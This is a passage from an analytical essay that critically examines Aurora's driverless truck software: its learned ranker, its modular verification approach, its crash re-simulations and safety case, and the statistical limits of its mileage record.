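However, this evidence doesn't establish that his group was first, so "among the first" would be a safer claim. An expert's route implies a preference for that route over the alternatives, but that differs from asking someone to compare two options. *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates*, a 2009 paper from another laboratory, also describes a learned function for ranking footholds.

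The 2025 paper is also relevant to Aurora's design. In it, Swamy and colleagues asked why developers of language models get better results when they train a reward model on human preferences and use it to train the writing model than when they train the writing model on the preferences directly. The reward model cannot add information to the preferences. They proved that both methods lead to the same result under idealized conditions, including that the reward model and the writing model can express equivalent things.

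In their experiments on summarizing text, the two-stage method still did better when both methods used the same starting model, preference data and optimizer. After testing several explanations, the authors favor the idea that judging an answer is simpler than producing one, and therefore easier to learn. They give the example of a maze, where a model can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it must know which way to turn at every junction. In another test, a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked the best summary from a batch about as well as one that matched the writing model's size.

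Choosing the best summary from a batch resembles how Aurora's ranker chooses among maneuvers, so the result gives some support to having a separate ranker. But judging a merge requires forecasting how other drivers will respond, which may be no easier than planning the merge, and a result on summaries doesn't test whether it is.

### From good training to a safe truck

Aurora combines several of these ideas. It learns the ranker's reward from expert driving and uses labeled simulated scenes where expert examples are scarce. Bagnell also lists DAgger among the techniques Aurora has publicly discussed using for years. Simulation suits DAgger because a simulated truck can make mistakes harmlessly and a labeler has time to think. Bagnell does not explain whether Aurora finds its scenes by running its own software and collecting the mistakes, which is the step that gives DAgger its advantage.

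Bagnell writes that, more often than not, the biggest improvements in the Aurora Driver came from better data instead of more sophisticated learning techniques. Aurora built its own labeling system, in which an offline version of the driving software drafts labels for people to check. The offline version can use what happened later in a recording, which the truck cannot do on the road.

The theorems are a good reason to prefer these methods to plain cloning, but they are very weak evidence that a truck is safe. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. An excess cost of 0.01 per 100 steps, the better of the two figures above, would still allow one extra crash every 10,000 steps, or one every 33 minutes at the kart's five decisions per second. To limit extra crashes to one per million miles at 65 mph, ε would have to be below about four in a billion. Expert drivers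 disagree with each other far more often than that, as the merging example shows. A real truck may do much better than the bound guarantees.

The bounds also concern expected cost, so they treat many slightly harsh stops as equal to one fatal collision if the totals match. They compare the model with the expert, so the baseline includes the expert's own crashes. DAgger learns only from situations that the model reaches during training, so a mistake that occurs once in a million miles will probably never appear unless engineers look for it.

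Learning a reward also leaves Urmson's stop-sign problem unsolved, because a reward that makes human driving probable also rewards common human faults. Suppose that seven in ten drivers roll through a certain kind of stop sign. The formula then gives rolling through a reward about 0.85 higher than stopping. Since the Aurora Driver follows the option with the highest score, it would roll through every time. For the same reason, it would avoid faults that only a minority of drivers commit. Aurora's expert drivers presumably stop more often than most people, but they will share some habits. Ratliff and colleagues found a similar problem in their own data, where people sometimes passed too close to obstacles and the software therefore learned to penalize obstacles too little.

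Bagnell answers that invariants and targeted labels cover the cases where expert examples are inadequate. This is convincing for stop signs, where the law is clear and engineers already know about the bad habit, but less so for faults without a sharp boundary. For example, most of Aurora's expert drivers might follow a little too closely in heavy traffic. No simple rule defines the right gap, and labelers who learned to drive on the same roads may not notice the problem.

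## Does the design make the system checkable, and what has been shown?

Some faults will get past both the fixed rules and the labelers. When one causes odd behavior on the road or in simulation, engineers have to trace that behavior to its source, and Bagnell argues that the system's internal predictions make this possible.

### Tracing a failure

In his example, a truck fails to move at a green light. With a pure end-to-end system, he writes, engineers could only look for more training data, retrain the model and hope that fixed the problem. In the Aurora Driver, they can compare each internal prediction with what happened at the intersection. If the recording shows that the software detected the signal and correctly read it as green, but wrongly forecast that an approaching car would run its red light, engineers can work on the forecast and leave the light-reading model alone.

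In Bagnell's hypothetical case, engineers collect more examples of cars approaching red lights, retrain the forecasting model, and test it on recordings it has not seen. He also wants them to work out how the fault got past earlier tests. His post does not describe a real fault that Aurora traced and fixed this way.

Forecasts are harder to grade than light colors. If the software gives a car a 20% chance of running a red light and the car stops, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Engineers have to check whether about a fifth of cars run the light across many similar cases. The truck may also have been right to hesitate. In *Preventing fatal collisions* (2023), Aurora's chief safety officer, Beuse, describes a truck that held back at an intersection because the software correctly predicted that another vehicle would run the light. A retrained model would have to prevent needless hesitation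 and still predict cases like that one.

Bagnell concedes that engineers "cannot expect to introspect arbitrarily deeply into statistical AI models", just as a person can report having thought a light was red without being able to explain why. If the software mistakes a green light for a red one, engineers may never learn whether glare, an unusual signal housing or something in the background caused the error. They then have to find more data and retrain, which is the remedy Bagnell finds unsatisfying in end-to-end systems. Aurora still has an advantage over those systems, because its engineers know what kind of data to look for and can test the repaired prediction directly.

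### Why separate checks need less data

Bagnell claims that Aurora can verify its system with "exponentially smaller quantities of data" because it can check each prediction separately. For example, engineers can test whether the software reads traffic lights correctly without trying every possible arrangement of the surrounding vehicles.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes five predictions, and each has to work in ten different conditions. Testing the predictions separately takes 5 × 10 = 50 cases, while testing every combination of conditions takes 10⁵ = 100,000. Adding a sixth prediction would raise the total to 60 cases for separate testing and to a million for testing every combination.

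The figure of 50 assumes that the conditions for one prediction don't affect another, but sometimes they do. For example, a tall trailer can hide a traffic light, so engineers also have to test light reading in different kinds of traffic. If two of the five predictions need joint testing, the count rises to 10 × 10 + 3 × 10 = 130, still far below 100,000. Bagnell's argument therefore still holds with a few interactions, as long as engineers know which ones to test.

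The comparison is somewhat unfair to end-to-end systems, though, because a developer would test one on a large sample of driving, rather than every combination, and estimate how often it fails. Separate checks help most with rare conditions that the sample might miss.

Parts that pass their own tests can also fail together. Suppose a planned merge leaves a margin of 10 meters. If the software underestimates an approaching car's speed by 1 meter per second, the car will be 6 meters closer than expected after six seconds. If the forecast places the car another 5 meters too far back, the total error is 11 meters, which exceeds the margin even though either error alone would fit within it.

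Repairs carry a similar risk. If the ranker has learned to allow for speed estimates that run slightly low, correcting the estimates could make its choices worse. Engineers therefore have to retest the whole system after they fix a part. Aurora accepts the general point in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), which states that "no single piece of evidence captures the totality of safety" and mentions complex interactions among the system's elements.

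### Testing the parts and the whole

Aurora describes several kinds of virtual test in its 2025 safety report. In perception tests, specialists label objects in recordings, such as debris in the lane, and engineers check whether new software detects them. Other tests compare the software's plan with what an expert driver did, such as when each starts a right turn. In synthetic tests, the software drives through invented scenes with other road users, and engineers vary the details.

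Some scenes come from ordinary trips, and others start as rare events that engineers modify to create more versions. For dangers its trucks have never encountered, Aurora uses a list of crash types from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Bagnell says Aurora also analyzes which situations its tests cover and uses large pretrained models to find interesting events in recordings.

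Realistic sensor data is difficult to simulate, and Aurora wrote in early 2025 that most of its perception tests came from real recordings. Relying on recordings is a problem for events that are both rare and hard to see. For example, Aurora collects data on pedestrians lying in the road by staging the scene on a closed track, with the person at various angles to the lane.

Aurora also tests on public roads with a trained operator at the wheel. If the operator takes over, engineers can replay the event in simulation to estimate what the truck would have done otherwise. Road tests show how real drivers respond to the truck, which a simulator can only approximate.

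Engineers can test only what they think of or come across. Aurora says the "core challenge" of this kind of safety work is dangerous situations that its engineers don't yet know about. In its example, a developer never considered that a truck might carry a windmill blade, so the developer's software tracks such a load badly.

The Safety Review Board, a group of Aurora's senior leaders, decides whether to release the software. It considers test results, safety metrics, remaining risks and the state of the safety case, and it can ask for more work before signing off. The process also accounts for business and legal risks. Each approval covers particular routes and conditions. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*, the first release in 2025 covered initial trips between Dallas and Houston, the second added night driving, and the third added the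 route to El Paso.

### The re-run of fatal crashes

In one simulation study, Aurora tested whether the Aurora Driver would have avoided real fatal crashes. Beuse writes that the team used the available data to recreate fatal collisions from 2018 to 2022 that involved human-driven Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class, on the route between Dallas and Houston. In 29 cases, the Aurora Driver could have been operating the vehicle that initiated the collision, and Beuse reports that it would have prevented all 29. Engineers then varied speeds and positions to make new versions, and Beuse describes the results as consistently strong but gives no pass rate.

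Simulation is a sensible way to study rare, severe crashes, because a developer would otherwise have to drive many billions of miles to learn about them (Scanlon, 2021). But 29 successes are a small sample. A system that failed in one of every ten such cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 29.

The 29 cases are also a selected group, and Beuse does not give the total number of collisions examined. They put the Aurora Driver in the vehicle that started the crash, so they do not test how well it avoids crashes that other drivers start.

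A more basic limit is that the study includes only crashes that human drivers had. A truck could avoid all of them and still crash where a person wouldn't, for instance by braking hard for a harmless plastic bag with a car close behind. To find such crashes, engineers would have to simulate trips that human drivers completed without trouble.

Recreated crashes can also differ from the originals. In Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), a similar study of 14 fatal crashes in Sacramento County, California, the company warns that it varied details from the police reports. It also distinguishes simulating the truck's decisions from simulating what its sensors would detect, which it does with a separate tool. Beuse credits the Texas result partly to the sensors, but he doesn't say whether the simulation tested them. If the simulator gave the software the position of every vehicle, the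 study assumed good perception instead of testing it.

Aurora makes a weaker claim about the California crashes, that the Aurora Driver would not have *caused* any of them. This claim still allows for crashes that the truck would not have prevented, such as a wrong-way driver hitting it head-on.

### The safety case and its reviewers

Aurora uses its test results as evidence in its safety case. The version for trucks without an operator had almost 500 claims (Aurora, 2022). The company assigns each claim to a team to gather evidence, then assesses whether that evidence is sufficient. The claims cover the driving system, how Aurora develops it, and how the company runs its trucks.

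Internal predictions fit this structure well. To support a claim that the truck obeys traffic lights, engineers can gather separate evidence that it detects the lights, reads them correctly and responds properly. With a single undifferentiated model, they would have to rely much more on tests of the whole system.

When Aurora launched its driverless service in 2025, it said Verifiable AI had played a "critical role" in closing the safety case. The launch text in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas* explains that the approach "uniquely enables" the company to examine and validate the truck's decisions. That role is plausible, but "uniquely" is too strong, because Waymo and GM also describe systems with readable intermediate outputs.

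An outsider can't judge how critical the tests of internal predictions were without knowing which claims depended on them and what their results were. Aurora has published its general framework of claims, but it does not appear to have published the evidence behind them. Beuse and Lieu recommend a comprehensive report that explains the claims and puts the evidence in context. They want every company to share its safety case openly, but they oppose making safety cases mandatory because companies might treat them as a formality. Aurora describes its 2025 safety report as a high-level guide.

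In 2024 an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, spent two months auditing how Aurora manages safety as an organization. Aurora reports that the auditors verified the effectiveness of its safety management system. The audit covered policies and procedures, not how the truck drives.

The 2026 audit by Edge Case came closer to examining the driving system itself. Over three months, its staff reviewed the structure of the whole safety case and chose a sample of the claims to review. In June, Edge Case announced that the safety case was well-structured, in line with industry best practices and actively maintained, and that hard facts supported Aurora's claims. The announcement contains no failure rates or list of weaknesses. It does not link to a full report or mention the learned models, so readers cannot tell whether the sample included tests of those models.

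Urmson sits on Edge Case's board, but the announcement states that he does not select projects or review or influence the content of reports. Aurora's payment does not discredit the finding, since companies often pay their own auditors. Still, publishing the full report would let others judge the finding.

### Missing intervention data

Amy Witherite, the founder of a Texas law firm, criticized Aurora's 2025 safety report for leaving out how often the automation had failed or needed human intervention, and under what circumstances. In Government Technology's *Prep Underway for Full Driverless Trucks on Texas Highways*, she also asked whether companies that stand to profit should decide if the trucks are safe. Aurora spokesperson Jake Martin replied that the company submits safety incidents to NHTSA and does not publish them independently.

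This reply only partly answers her. Aurora says it sends regulators mandatory reports, such as crash information, but Witherite also asked about cases in which a person stepped in before anything happened. Aurora has occasionally published incidents itself, including 2023 case studies of a collision and an encounter with dangerous debris, but a few chosen cases cannot show how often such things happen.

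By launch, the Aurora Driver had covered three million miles with operators aboard and about 1,200 miles without a driver. The supervised miles provide much more evidence, but interpreting them requires knowing when the operators took over. A raw count of interventions could mislead, because Aurora trains operators to act whenever they think an unsafe situation might develop. It would be more useful to know how many interventions ended in a collision when engineers replayed them without the operator. Aurora's safety report describes the replays but does not give this number.

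### What the mileage can prove

Aurora announced in October 2025 that it had passed 100,000 driverless miles (Aurora, 2025). By June 2026 the total was 440,000, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026).

TribLive reported that Aurora described its record at 100,000 miles as a "perfect driverless safety record". The phrase could mean that the trucks had no collisions, or only that they had none that Aurora attributes to the Aurora Driver. Under the second meaning, Aurora decides which collisions count against its product. A count of every collision, whoever caused it, would have to come from the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA.

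Aurora's "driverless" trucks sometimes carried a human observer, according to TribLive. In October 2025 the company was still planning to deploy trucks "without a partner-requested observer" the following year. If an observer could have intervened, miles driven with one aboard are weaker evidence of how the truck performs alone.

Even 440,000 miles without a crash would prove little about the rate of serious crashes. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN). This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so N crash-free miles rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/N. For 440,000 miles, that limit is about 7 crashes per million miles.

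Fatal crashes are far rarer than that. Aurora (2026) cites 5,900 deaths in large-truck accidents in 2022, and Urmson, in testimony to Congress, cited about 300 billion miles a year for American trucking. That works out to roughly 2 deaths per 100 million miles. The estimate is rough because the mileage figure dates from 2020 and the deaths include crashes that other drivers caused. The limit of 7 per million miles is about 350 times higher. Aurora would need to drive about 150 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with the same confidence, that its trucks' fatal crash rate is below 2 per 100 million miles.

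That distance is now feasible. Paxton reports that the carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-powered trucks. If each drove 150,000 miles a year, they would cover 150 million miles in two years. Less severe collisions are more common, so Aurora could estimate their rate sooner. For example, it would need about 1.5 million miles without a collision to exclude a rate above 2 per million miles.

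The calculation also assumes that the truck stays the same, but it has changed. Aurora made several software releases during the period, and it launched its second-generation trucks in July 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The company's 2026 presentation lists a range of 1,000 meters for the next version of its lidar, more than twice the figure in the 2025 safety report. The new trucks may well be safer, but the first 440,000 miles are only indirect evidence of that.

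Testing internal predictions separately is valuable partly because it avoids this long wait. By the same formula, 300,000 correct readings of recorded traffic lights would rule out an error rate above 1 in 100,000. Engineers could repeat such a test on every new version of the software without more driving. The recordings would have to be varied, because thousands of images of the same light are much weaker evidence than images of thousands of different lights.

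A good crash record would not show which part of the design prevented crashes. Long-range sensors, a cruising speed of 65 mph, carefully chosen routes and limits on driving in bad weather could all help, whatever planner the truck used. To isolate the effect of Verifiable AI, Aurora could run the same simulated scenes with its invariants switched on and off. It could also compare the current planner with the fully end-to-end systems that Bagnell says the company built, using the same sensors and routes. Aurora does not appear to have published either comparison.
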